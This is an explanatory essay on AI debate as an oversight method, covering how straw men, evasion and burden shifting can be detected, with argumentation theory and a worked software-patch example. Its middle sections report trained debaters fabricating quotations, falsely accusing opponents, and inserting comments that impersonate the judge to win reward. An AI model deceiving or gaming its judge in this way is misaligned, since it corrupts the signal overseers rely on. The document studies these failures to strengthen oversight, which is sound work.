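# Detecting straw men, evasion and burden shifting in AI debate

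## AI debate and three unfair moves

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person or a weaker model that knows less or can do less than the debaters. The hope is that a judge who could not find the right answer can still tell which side argued better. But a debater can win unfairly. It can attack a position that its opponent never took (a straw man), respond to a question without answering it (evasion), or meet a challenge to its own claim by demanding that the challenger disprove it (burden shifting). Argumentation theory, which studies how people argue and how they should, treats these moves as violations of the rules of discussion. If that is right, a judge or a program might catch them by checking the record of the debate,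 without knowing the answer to the question.

### The game and its conjecture

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate*, while working at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum. Irving and his colleagues intended debate as a training method, in which the debaters improve by competing against copies of themselves for the judge's vote. After training, a user needs only the opening answer.

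"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. This continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than covering every consideration that bears on the trip. Each player looks for the other's weakest point, and exposing one bad argument is enough to win, even if the opponent gave several.

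All of this depends on the paper's central claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater that trains to win should learn that honesty is the better strategy, and nobody has to define honesty in advance. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, but they treated it as an empirical conjecture and ran one small test. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels in total to a judge program that saw nothing else. The honest program argued for the true digit, and the dishonest program argued for a false one. The judge named 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9% of the debates.

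Debates in natural language have had less consistent results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical claims that few lay people know. Human judges choosing between two statements were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, did not help them. Results for AI judges ranged from a gain for GPT-5.2 (84.9% to 90.4%) to a loss for the small model Gemma-3-4b (72.3% to 47.5%).

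Carro and colleagues think one finding from the same experiments could challenge the 2018 conjecture. When three copies of one model discussed a debate as a panel, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). This is fairly weak evidence against the conjecture, because it concerns judges persuading each other after the debate, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy figures also don't show whether a judge who went wrong misunderstood a sound argument or fell for a trick.

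### Why an unfair move has to cost the win

Refuting a lie requires a definite claim from the liar, a refutation that addresses that claim, and a judge who recognizes the refutation and votes accordingly. With a straw man, a dishonest debater can use the same process against a true claim by replacing it with a false one and refuting that. Since one exposed flaw is enough to win, one invented flaw may be enough too. A debater can also evade by never committing to a definite claim, which leaves its opponent nothing to refute. Burden shifting can leave the honest debater with an endless task, such as proving that something will never happen, in a debate with a fixed number of short turns.

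Some evidence suggests that liars do worse when they have to commit to specifics. In the digit experiment, the honest side won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name its false digit before play began, and 74.4% when it did not. With four pixels, the honest side's win rate fell from 85.2% to 59.7% without that commitment. The comparison is imperfect because, without the commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the work, also describes informal games in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct. A liar allowed to dodge questions would have needed that help less.

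To discourage straw men, a judge has to penalize them as well as notice them. Suppose that a dishonest debater wins 30% of its debates when it argues fairly and 50% when it uses a straw man that nobody notices. If a judge who notices the straw man simply ignores it, the debater loses only the turn it spent and its win rate falls back to about 30%. Using straw men therefore still raises its win rate on average, unless the judge notices every one. Now suppose that the debater loses the debate whenever the judge notices. If the judge notices with probability $p$, the debater wins $0.5(1-p)$ of the time, which drops below 30% once $p$ exceeds 0.4. With this penalty, even a judge who misses half of the straw men can discourage them.

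Irving and colleagues anticipated this and suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this restriction as an automatic vote against a debater caught in a lie. The paper explains that if lies are easier to refute than truths under optimal play, the restriction implies that an optimal debater never lies. However, a judge who votes for whichever answer now looks more likely will often not impose the penalty, because B's lie may be only weak evidence that A is right.

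Telling debaters to be fair does not replace a penalty for unfair moves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The critic's reward was the share of judge votes that went against the solver. One version of its prompt cast it as an "Honest Broker" who must confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Over training, the critic stopped following this instruction and became just as adversarial as one prompted to attack. When the researchers also weakened the judge, the critic routinely fabricated quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Debate still did better than training against the judge alone in these experiments, but they show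 that a debater can learn to misrepresent its opponent from the reward, without being told to.

### A debate about a software patch

An invented case makes the moves easier to compare. A company has to decide whether a software patch can go to a trial group of users. Debater A argues that the patch passed its load test (a simulation of many people using the software at once) and can go to the trial group. Debater B argues that the patch is unsafe. Suppose A is right, which makes A the honest debater.

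| Move | B's unfair version | A fair look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | "A says the patch can never fail." | "A says that a passed load test is enough for a trial group." |
| Evasion | A asks which fault makes the patch unsafe. B replies: "What counts as load?" | A asks whether B accepts the test result. B replies: "What counts as load? If you tested peak traffic, yes." |
| Burden shifting | A asks for evidence that the patch is unsafe. B replies: "Prove it will not fail." | A has just claimed that the patch is ready. B replies: "Why does a load test show that?" |

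B's straw man is a false statement about the debate, so a judge who knows nothing about software can look up what A said and find no claim that the patch can never fail. Searching for an exact match isn't enough, because it would also flag the fair paraphrase, which changes A's words too. A restatement is fair if it keeps the strength and scope of A's standpoint, the position A has put forward and can be asked to defend. This is sometimes hard to judge. If B says "then A would release anything that passes a load test", B may be drawing out a real consequence of A's argument or may be exaggerating the argument, depending on premises that A never stated.

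The evasive reply contains no false statement, so a rule against lying does not prohibit it. "What counts as load?" is a reasonable question if B needs the answer to say whether it accepts the test. It is an evasion if A has asked B to name a fault, because B can do that without settling what load means. A detector therefore cannot distinguish the two uses from the sentence alone. It needs the question that came before, and sometimes also the next turn, to check whether B answers after getting its clarification.

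A detector of burden shifting has to know who claimed what. Both debaters here have made a claim, and each owes reasons for its own (the burden of proof). B may ask A for evidence that the patch is ready, but not as its whole reply when A asks why the patch is unsafe. The demand "Prove it will not fail" also sets the bar far above anything A asserted, so it is a straw man too. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), a paper on controlling the style of a language model's output, uses an instruction for burden-shifting debate that tells the model to demand "an impossibly high standard of proof". If the company's own policy puts the burden on whoever wants to release software, however, B can fairly ask A for strong evidence of safety, though still not for proof that the patch will never fail.

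### Noticing, naming and judging

A judge who reads B's reply about load can do well or badly at three separate tasks: noticing that something is wrong with the reply, identifying it as evasion, and reaching the right verdict on the patch.

In practice, a model can detect a fallacy without naming it correctly. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks for language models, includes two arguments that appeal to emotion. Llama-3.3-70b labelled one a false dilemma, and Mistral-22b labelled the other a fallacy of relevance. Both labels were wrong, and a scorer that counts only names would treat these models like one that found nothing wrong. For oversight, a wrong name may matter little as long as the judge discounts the argument. It matters more if the remedy depends on the name, because an evasion calls for repeating the question and a straw man calls for going back to the opponent's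 words.

The verdict is an even less direct measure of whether the judge noticed the unfair moves. A judge can side with A because the load test sounds convincing, and never notice B's tricks. A judge can also spot every trick and be wrong to vote against B, because a debater may argue unfairly for a true conclusion. If the patch did corrupt user data, "prove it will not fail" would be just as unfair, but B would be right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) measures verdicts directly, using detective stories whose culprit is known to test whether a manipulated argument pulls the judge towards the side that uses it. A shift in verdicts shows that the manipulation worked on the judge, but not whether the judge could have pointed to the faulty sentence.

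### Who could catch the move

The opponent is the obvious first candidate for catching a straw man. Debater A can compare B's version with its own claim and has a strong incentive to object if B distorts it. When Kenton and colleagues gave the solver a turn to rebut the critic, a weakened judge tracked the truth better, and the solver's accuracy came close to the level it reached with the stronger judge. The rebuttals included capital letters and accusations against the critic. But A can also gain by calling a fair paraphrase a straw man, so someone still has to check the objection.

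The judge usually has to spot these moves while also following an argument that may be too difficult for them. A separate classifier, a program that reads each reply in context and labels it, would take over part of this work and has no stake in the outcome. But if its labels feed into the debaters' reward, training will favor unfair replies that the classifier fails to catch. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen to a fixed judge in their comparison condition without a critic. The solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training.

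The protocol itself can also catch unfair moves, or make catching them unnecessary. For example, the rule that each player must name its digit in advance works without anyone having to notice a change of story. In the patch debate, a protocol could require B to quote the sentence it is attacking. That would block "A says the patch can never fail", but B could still quote a real sentence and misread it.

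### Measuring a detector

Suppose B makes 100 replies over many debates, and a careful human reader marks 10 of them as straw men. A classifier run on the same replies flags 12.

| | Reader: straw man | Reader: fair |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 6 | 6 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 4 | 84 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 6 of 12 or 0.50. Recall is the share of real straw men that the classifier finds, 6 of 10 or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.55. The same calculation for the fair replies gives 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, here 0.74, so the 10 straw men count as much as the 90 fair replies. The classifier is right 90% of the time, but so is a program that never flags anything, and that program's macro-F1 is only 0.47. With separate labels for straw man, evasion, burden shifting and fair reply,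 macro-F1 would average four scores.

Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce. Put a second human reader in the classifier's place, with the same counts. The readers agree on 90 replies of 100. But one marks 12% as straw men and the other 10%, and two people marking at random at those rates would already agree $0.12 \times 0.10 + 0.88 \times 0.90 = 0.804$ of the time. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that they actually fill:

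$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. If careful readers only reach 0.49, a classifier's score against one reader's labels partly reflects that reader's taste.

Precision also depends heavily on how common the move is. In the example, half of the flags are on fair replies, which is already bad if a flag makes a debater lose. If only 10 in 1,000 replies were straw men, the same classifier, which finds 60% of straw men and wrongly flags one fair reply in 15, would catch 6 straw men and flag 66 fair replies. Its precision would fall from 0.50 to about 0.08.

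## Fallacies as broken rules of discussion

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam, defines a fallacy as a move that breaks a rule of reasonable discussion. This gives people a standard for marking replies as straw men or burden shifting. An older tradition defined a fallacy as an argument that looks valid but isn't. That definition doesn't cover a debater who replies "Prove it will not fail", because the reply contains no argument. The reply is still a fault because it keeps everyone from finding out what supports the debater's own claim.

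### Four stages and ten rules

The rules describe an ideal exchange, called a critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. *Rules for a critical discussion*, a chapter of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's 2004 book, starts from critical rationalism, roughly the view that no claim is beyond doubt and that reasonable people expose their claims to criticism.

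Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, divide the discussion into four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties establish that they disagree. In the patch debate, A says the patch is ready for the trial group and B says it is unsafe. In the opening stage, they settle who has to defend what and which facts both accept, such as the result of the load test. In the argumentation stage, they defend their standpoints against doubt and criticism. In the concluding stage, they decide whether a defence succeeded. Real arguments rarely follow this order, and people usually take the opening stage for granted. The model is a standard for judging discussions, not a description of how they happen.

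The table gives the ten rules in van Eemeren and Garssen's order, each with an invented breach by B.

| Rule | What it requires | A breach by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Neither side stops the other from stating a standpoint or doubting one. | "A has no right to question me about safety." |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Whoever puts forward a standpoint defends it on request. | "Prove it will not fail." |
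| 3. Standpoint | An attack addresses the standpoint that the other side actually put forward. | "A says the patch can never fail." |
| 4. Relevance | A defence consists of arguments that bear on the standpoint. | "Thousands of families trust this company." |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Nobody invents unstated premises for the other side or disowns their own. | "A assumes that heavy load is the only thing that can break a patch." |
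| 6. Starting point | Nobody misreports what both sides have accepted. | "We both agree that the load test was flawed." |
| 7. Validity | Reasoning that a party spells out in full is logically valid. | "Faulty patches slow the server. This patch slows the server, so it is faulty." |
| 8. Argument scheme | Other reasoning uses a suitable pattern of argument and applies it correctly. | "A well-known actor warns against this patch." |
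| 9. Concluding | A party drops a standpoint after a failed defence, and drops its doubt after a successful one. | "A has not proved the patch safe, so it is unsafe." |
| 10. Language use | The parties write clearly and don't deliberately misread each other. | "The patch has issues." |

Sorting fallacies by rule sometimes splits a traditional category. An appeal to authority, for example, can break three different rules. A debater who says "take it from me" refuses to defend a standpoint (rule 2), one who relies only on its own qualifications offers something other than argument (rule 4), and one who cites a non-expert misuses a legitimate kind of argument (rule 8). With a single label for all three, a detector would have to find things that have little in common.

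The rules also differ in how much a checker has to know. Rules 2, 3 and 6 concern who said or accepted what, so someone with only the transcript can often apply them. Burden shifting and straw men fall under rules 2 and 3, so a checker can often catch them without knowing whether the patch is safe. Applying rule 8 takes some knowledge of the subject, such as whether a source is an expert on servers. Rule 9 depends on whether the defence succeeded, which is close to the question the judge has to answer.

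### What counts as a straw man

A checker deciding whether B has used a straw man has to establish what A said, what B attributed to A, and whether the difference makes A easier to attack. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, defines the last condition by purpose, saying that the misrepresentation has to serve a refutation. If B says that A's load test ran on Tuesday when it ran on Monday, B has misreported A without making A easier to attack.

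"A says the patch can never fail" meets all three conditions. It is stronger than A's claim and harder to defend, because a single conceivable failure refutes it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, describe the straw man as a way of giving the defender a heavier burden of proof than the defender took on, by exaggerating the scope of a standpoint. They add that a party can protect itself by stating the limits of its claim at the start, because it then does not have to defend anything beyond them. If A opens with "ready for a trial group, where we expect to find some bugs", B's exaggeration becomes much easier to spot.

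The first condition is complicated because people mean more than they literally say. Walton and Macagno's *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* takes nine steps to determine whether someone committed a straw man. It uses linguistic pragmatics, the study of how speakers convey this additional meaning, to reconstruct what a speaker said and meant.

The unexpressed premise rule covers what A left unsaid. A argues that the patch passed its load test and can therefore go to the trial group. This argument needs a connecting premise, such as "a passed load test is enough for a trial group". B's version, that heavy load is the only thing that can break a patch, is much stronger than the argument requires. A may expect other faults and see a small trial as a good way to find them. But A can also break the rule by saying "I never claimed that a load test is enough", because without some such premise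 the test result doesn't support A's standpoint.

Van Eemeren and Garssen hold both sides to the premises that a careful reconstruction of the argument would attribute to the arguer. A rough test is to remove the disputed premise. If A's argument still works, B shouldn't have attributed the premise to A, and if the argument fails, A can't deny relying on it. This won't settle every case, since more than one premise can fill the same gap. For example, A might be assuming that the load test covers the main risks, or that the trial is so small that the remaining risks don't matter.

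### Weak men and hollow men

A critic can also misrepresent the opposition without misquoting anyone. In 2006, the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished two forms of the straw man, which Ribeiro (2008) summarizes in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* In the representation form, the critic distorts a particular argument. In the selection form, the critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so makes the opposition look weaker than it is. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, call the selection form a weak man, and add the hollow man, where the critic attacks a view that no actual opponent holds. A weak man can rest on accurate quotation, as *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) notes. The same paper argues that there is an opposite fault, the iron man, which is improperly making an opponent's argument look stronger than it is.

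In the patch debate, B would be using a weak man if it quoted a careless forum post in favour of the patch, refuted it, and claimed to have refuted the case for release. "Some people think bugs don't matter" would be a hollow man. Aikin and Casey say that the only way to detect a straw man is to know the correct representation. The transcript records what A said, so distortion of A's words is the easiest of these forms to check. Checking quotations doesn't expose a weak man, because the quotations can be accurate. The judge has to know that a better case exists, and a judge who depends on the debaters for information may not know this.

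With only two parties, though, the judge can dismiss attacks on outsiders, including the one on the forum post, as irrelevant. B can still use a narrower version of the weak man by attacking the worst of A's arguments and declaring A's standpoint refuted. In pragma-dialectics, a standpoint that rests on several independent arguments still stands if one of them fails. But in the game that Irving and colleagues designed, one exposed flaw can decide the outcome, which rewards something that looks a lot like the selection form. This may be harmless if the honest debater learns to offer only arguments it can defend. It would be a problem on questions where the right answer rests on many imperfect pieces of evidence.

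### Evading the burden and shifting it

A party can break the obligation-to-defend rule in two ways. In *The Opening Stage*, a chapter on this rule, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009) say that a party evades the burden of proof when it treats its standpoint as needing no defence, and shifts the burden when it demands that the doubter prove the opposite. A debater can also evade questions that have nothing to do with defending a standpoint, such as what it meant by a word.

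The chapter describes three ways to evade the burden of proof. The speaker can present the standpoint as self-evident ("That speaks for itself"), vouch for it personally ("I guarantee you"), or word it so that nothing could count against it. Someone who says that the French are hedonists "by nature" can dismiss every counterexample as a superficial exception. B could do the same by calling the patch "inherently" unsafe and treating each clean test as a sign that the danger hasn't appeared yet.

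In the chapter's example of burden shifting, a speaker claims that newspaper journalists are becoming less objective. When asked why, the speaker tells the questioner to explain why journalists are just as objective as they used to be. The questioner has only expressed doubt, but the speaker treats this as an opposing standpoint and makes the questioner defend it, while never defending the original claim. So even this simple case of burden shifting contains something close to a straw man.

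It also depends on the dispute about journalists being non-mixed, which means that only one side has a standpoint and the other merely doubts it. In a mixed dispute, both sides have standpoints and each bears the burden of proof for its own. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels confine shifting in the strict sense to non-mixed disputes, because it works by turning them into mixed ones. AI debates are usually mixed from the start, since each debater has an answer to defend. When B says "Prove it will not fail", a checker who only asks whether A has a burden of proof will see that A does, and may wrongly find no fault with B.

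Van Eemeren and Houtlosser describe another trick that suits mixed disputes, in which a party presents a negative standpoint as doubt. B's answer is that the patch is unsafe, but under pressure B may retreat to "I'm just not convinced that it's ready". This sounds modest, and it leaves B with nothing to defend. Whether the retreat is legitimate depends on the protocol. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, where a critic attacks a solver's work, the critic could reasonably only ask questions, but it takes on its own burden of proof once it says that a particular step is wrong.

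If both sides owe a defence, someone still has to go first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser suggest starting with the standpoint that is easier to defend. They appeal to fairness and to civil law, which recognizes that a negative fact is often harder to prove than a concrete incident. In the patch debate, B would go first, because naming a fault is easier than showing that there are none. The nineteenth-century rhetorician Richard Whately instead put the burden on whoever disputes an existing presumption, such as one in favour of current institutions. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser reply that in a mixed dispute both standpoints need defending, and that people often disagree about what the status quo is. They do accept presumptions that the parties agree on in the opening stage, which could include a company policy that puts the burden on whoever wants to release software.

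The burden also ends once a defence succeeds. The defender doesn't have to repeat it to the same opponent from the same starting points, and an opponent who keeps asking questions the defender has already answered is committing a fallacy too. To apply this rule, a checker needs a record of what each side has claimed and conceded, known in formal dialogue systems as a commitment store. The checker must also avoid treating every reply a debater owes as a burden of proof. Nicholas Rescher and Douglas Walton held that a plausible first argument shifts the burden to the other side. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think it shifts only the initiative. Once A has cited the load test, it is B's turn to respond, but B can just ask why a load test is enough and doesn't have to prove anything.

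### What ordinary arguers notice

Rules written by theorists might not match what anyone else considers fair, and *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) examines how such rules can be justified. Van Eemeren and Garssen argue that the rules should help to resolve disagreements, which they consider a matter for theoretical analysis, and that people who argue should accept them, which requires experiments. A project that ran from 1996 to 2008 tested 24 types of fallacy. Participants read short dialogues and rated how reasonable one contribution was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral. Every type scored below 4 on average except the *tu quoque*, which answers a criticism by accusing the critic of inconsistency. The tests covered breaches of rules 1, 2, 8 and 9, so they provide no evidence about straw men.

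The experiments on the obligation-to-defend rule produced these averages:

| Move | Participants | Unfair version | Fair moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the burden | 39 students | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Presenting the claim as self-evident | 32 students | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Guaranteeing it with a promise | 154 people | 3.29 | 5.18 |
| Guaranteeing it with an appeal to trust | 154 people | 2.77 | 5.14 |
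| Making it immune to criticism | 38 pupils | 2.93 | 4.76 |

In the first experiment, each student rated 48 dialogues. Twelve contained burden shifting, 24 contained personal attacks of two kinds, and 12 contained no fallacy. In the burden-shifting dialogues, one speaker made a claim, the other asked why, and the first demanded proof of the opposite. Students rated burden shifting about as harshly as a direct insult to the opponent (2.75). To check whether students were reacting to rudeness, the researchers asked 20 of them to explain some of their ratings. About three quarters could say more or less accurately what was wrong with the argument, and politeness hardly came up.

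The last row of the table deserves little weight because a third of its dialogues concerned the same trick, and the pupils seem to have worked out what the experiment was about. Two pupils rewrote the stereotypes, changing "The French are hedonists" to "The Dutch are stingy".

The explanations are more informative than the ratings. With burden shifting, most students could state the rule, in words like "Whoever alleges, has to prove". When the speaker called the claim self-evident, barely a third of participants stated the rule. When the speaker personally guaranteed the claim, nobody did, although 76% of the comments that the researchers could interpret showed some insight into the problem. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels conclude that phrases like "you prove it" bring the rule to mind, and that people don't have a general rule they apply to every breach. A debater could therefore probably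 make the same move less noticeable by wording it differently. The experiments used clear-cut examples that were a few lines long and free of loaded content. They show that people dislike obvious breaches when asked to rate a particular line, which is much easier than catching a disguised breach during a technical debate.

*Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (2014) separates the norm that a straw man violates from the mental mistake that makes reasonable listeners accept it. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) studied that mistake in three experiments with French dialogues, varying the wording of the straw man. Participants accepted a distortion more readily when it targeted the argument for a standpoint rather than the standpoint itself. They accepted it less readily after *puisque* (roughly "since"), which presents what follows as something the other person has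 already said. They accepted it more readily when it stayed close to the opponent's explicit words. For example, if a speaker says that having a child means a lot of expenses, listeners accept "financial ruin" more readily than "it's only about the money".

The last result is worrying for AI debate because a language model can easily keep its opponent's sentence and change one noun. A checker that measures how much wording two sentences share would rate such a reply as the most faithful. The result for *puisque* is more encouraging, because if an explicit attribution makes readers compare the two versions, a protocol could require debaters to write "A said that..." before every attack.

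Schumann's 2022 experiments measured how clearly readers see that a straw man is an attack. She asked 37 French speakers to read 40 two-turn dialogues and rate, on a six-point scale, how far the second speaker seemed to agree with the first. Another 38 people rated disagreement, and she reversed their scores to analyse the groups together. Perceived agreement with the first speaker's reason was 4.65 after a fair reformulation and 4.04 after a straw man. For the first speaker's proposal, the scores were 4.65 and 4.42. Schumann concludes that people notice the disagreement, and the differences are statistically clear. However, both straw man scores are well on the side of agreement, so the typical reader thought that the speaker who had distorted the argument broadly agreed with it. This may be partly because the second speaker always began by endorsing a consequence of the first speaker's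 view ("Let's raise the family allowance").

Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009) found that a straw man in a political statement persuaded people more when the issue mattered little to them. A model that judges thousands of debates may or may not respond to straw men as these indifferent people did.

### Does the kind of conversation decide?

Walton objected to using a single model of discussion for every fallacy. *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which he wrote with Erik Krabbe, distinguishes several types of dialogue, including persuasion, inquiry, negotiation and deliberation, each with its own goal and standards. On this view, a move can be legitimate in one type and fallacious in another. For example, a threat to walk away is normal in a negotiation over the price of the patch but fallacious in an inquiry into whether the patch corrupts data. Many fallacies arise, on the same view, when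 a speaker switches types without the other side's agreement.

The Amsterdam experiments offer some support for this, but only for certain moves. In the burden-shifting study, participants found the *tu quoque* mildly acceptable in domestic conversations (4.17) and political debates (4.33), but unreasonable in scientific discussions (2.83). Their ratings of burden shifting hardly depended on the setting (2.52, 2.01 and 2.58). At least in simple cases, people seem to expect speakers to back up their claims in any kind of conversation.

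Pragma-dialecticians can also largely allow for context without giving up the rules. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser accept that the type of text affects which tactics are admissible. Someone answering accusations, for instance, has to respond to points that another speaker could leave aside. The parties can also agree on an unusual division of labour, as when a doubter plays devil's advocate and defends a view. An AI debate has an advantage over most conversations because its designers can write down in advance what kind of dialogue it is and who has to prove what. If they don't, the two theories may lead to different verdicts on the same reply. B's demand for strong evidence of safety is reasonable if the debate is a deliberation about whether to take a risk, but in an inquiry into whether the patch has a fault, B would have to produce some evidence of one.

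### Obeying the rules and reaching the truth

Other critics object that two people can follow every rule and agree on something false. Epistemic theories of argument, such as those of Rescher and of John Biro and Harvey Siegel, hold that a good argument must justify belief in its conclusion. In pragma-dialectics, by contrast, the discussion ends when the defender's arguments have satisfied the opponent, and the starting points can be anything both sides accept, for whatever reason. If A and B both wrongly believe that the load test simulated peak traffic, following the ten rules won't reveal the mistake.

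Van Eemeren and Houtlosser accept that their standard is acceptability. They defend it on the grounds that people also argue about policies and moral questions, so an approach built around truth and plausibility covers only some arguments. This is a fair defence of a general theory of argumentation, but it doesn't help much with AI debate, where the judge usually wants to know which answer is correct. If a debater breaks none of the rules, that is useful evidence about how it argued but fairly weak evidence that its answer is right.

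Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), went further and proposed judging many traditional fallacies by probability. Their best-known case is the argument from ignorance, which infers that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse, as in "Nobody has found a fault in the patch, so it has none." Hahn and Oaksford hold that these arguments can be weak or strong, depending on how likely a search was to find a fault if there was one and on what people believed beforehand.

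Suppose that 80% of patches at this stage are sound, and that 95% of sound patches pass the load test. If only 20% of faulty patches pass, the probability that a patch is sound, given that it passed, is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.20} = 0.95$$

If 90% of faulty patches pass, the same calculation gives 0.81, barely above the initial 0.80. The two arguments have the same form and differ only in the quality of the test.

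This is a serious problem for a detector that flags arguments by their form, since it would flag good arguments from ignorance along with bad ones. It is less of a problem for the rule against burden shifting. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels treat burden shifting and the argument from ignorance as different faults that people often confuse. A party shifts the burden in the opening stage by refusing to give reasons, and argues from ignorance at the end by drawing a conclusion from the lack of proof. A calculation like the one above can show how much a passed test supports A's claim, but A must still produce the test when B asks.

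The two approaches agree about B's extreme demand. Nobody can prove that a piece of complex software will never fail in use, so the absence of such a proof is about equally likely whether the software is safe or not. It therefore leaves the probability that the software is safe about where it was. Hahn and Oaksford have also questioned how large a role the burden of proof should play outside the law. A court has to reach a decision and so needs a threshold of evidence, while people in a discussion may only want to become more or less confident. AI debate is closer to the court because the judge has to pick a winner. If the evidence is balanced, a stated burden of proof breaks the tie more predictably than leaving the choice to the judge.

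### A cooperative code in a contest

The critical discussion is an ideal for people who want to resolve a disagreement, while debaters in a zero-sum game want to win. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser see nothing inconsistent in trying to resolve a dispute in one's own favour. They call the attempt to make the strongest possible case while avoiding clearly unreasonable moves "strategic maneuvering". A fallacy occurs when the wish to win leads someone to make an unreasonable move. They also expect people who do this to keep up an appearance of reasonableness. Van Eemeren and Garssen now treat the exploitation of hidden fallacies as a vital topic for research.

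People usually have a reason besides winning to follow the rules of argument, such as protecting their reputation. A debater trained only on the judge's votes has no such reason, so the code can define violations, but someone else has to enforce it. Some of the rules also need to change. The concluding rule requires the losing side to withdraw its standpoint, which a debater playing to win has no reason to do, so the judge takes over that stage. The protocol also has to set the standpoints and burdens of proof in the opening stage, before the first argument, because each debater would otherwise claim the lighter burden.

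A contest may be better than a cooperative discussion at exposing false premises. Two cooperating parties can share a false premise and never examine it, as the epistemic critics worry, but an honest debater gains by challenging one that helps its opponent. This protection is weaker when the debaters are copies of one model, because they are likely to share many mistakes.

The code also applies to false accusations of unfairness. If A says "that's a straw man", A has made a claim about the debate and must defend it under rule 2. A would have to quote its own sentence and B's version of it, and say what changed.

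## A formal dialogue system applied to language models

A program that checks a debate for straw men and burden shifting needs a record of what each side has claimed and a list of the replies that each kind of statement allows. A dialogue system provides both. It is a formal set of permitted moves and replies, with rules for updating each side's commitments. Philosophers designed the first modern ones for human arguers, and in 2026 researchers in Britain ran debates between people and language models under one of these systems. They used it to decide who won and did not look for fallacies, but we can still work out from its rules how a program would detect a straw man or burden shifting, and where it would make mistakes.

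### What goes into a commitment store

Charles Hamblin started the modern study of dialogue systems in 1970 with his book *Fallacies*. His commitment store is a public list of the claims each party has made or conceded and not withdrawn. Walton explains that Hamblin inferred commitment from what people say and do rather than treating it as a state of mind. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives the example of an accused man who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. His store still contains the claim that he is innocent. Commitment stores suit AI debate because nobody has to find out what a language model believes to hold it to what it said.

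Later systems differ on what belongs in the store. In one that Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, silence counts as consent, so a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it. Even a challenge adds to the hearer's store. If B asks A why the patch can never fail, the claim that it can never fail goes into A's store and stays there until A withdraws it. A debater could therefore create a straw man while following the rules, and an opponent with only a few short turns might not have room to withdraw every claim added this way.

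Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* distinguishes assertions from concessions. Both go on the record, but only assertions carry a burden of proof. If B concedes that the patch passed its load test, A can build on that concession but can't ask B to prove it. The book also allows for "dark-side" commitments, which a party brings to the dialogue and may not know it has. Prakken sets these aside as hard to model on a computer. An AI debate could hardly use them either, since they are by definition not in the transcript.

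### Six moves and their replies

Prakken reviewed these systems and several others and listed the moves, replies and updates that most of them share. In the table, *p* is any statement and *S* is a set of reasons.

| Move | Meaning | Usual replies | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | *p* is the case | why *p*, claim not-*p*, concede *p* | adds *p* |
| why *p* | give me reasons for *p* | *p* since *S*, retract *p* | none |
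| *p* since *S* | *S* are my reasons for *p* | why or concede, for any reason in *S* | adds the reasons in *S* |
| concede *p* | I accept *p* | none | adds *p* |
| retract *p* | I don't hold *p*, or no longer do | none | removes *p* |
| question *p* | do you think that *p*? | claim *p*, claim not-*p*, retract *p* | none |

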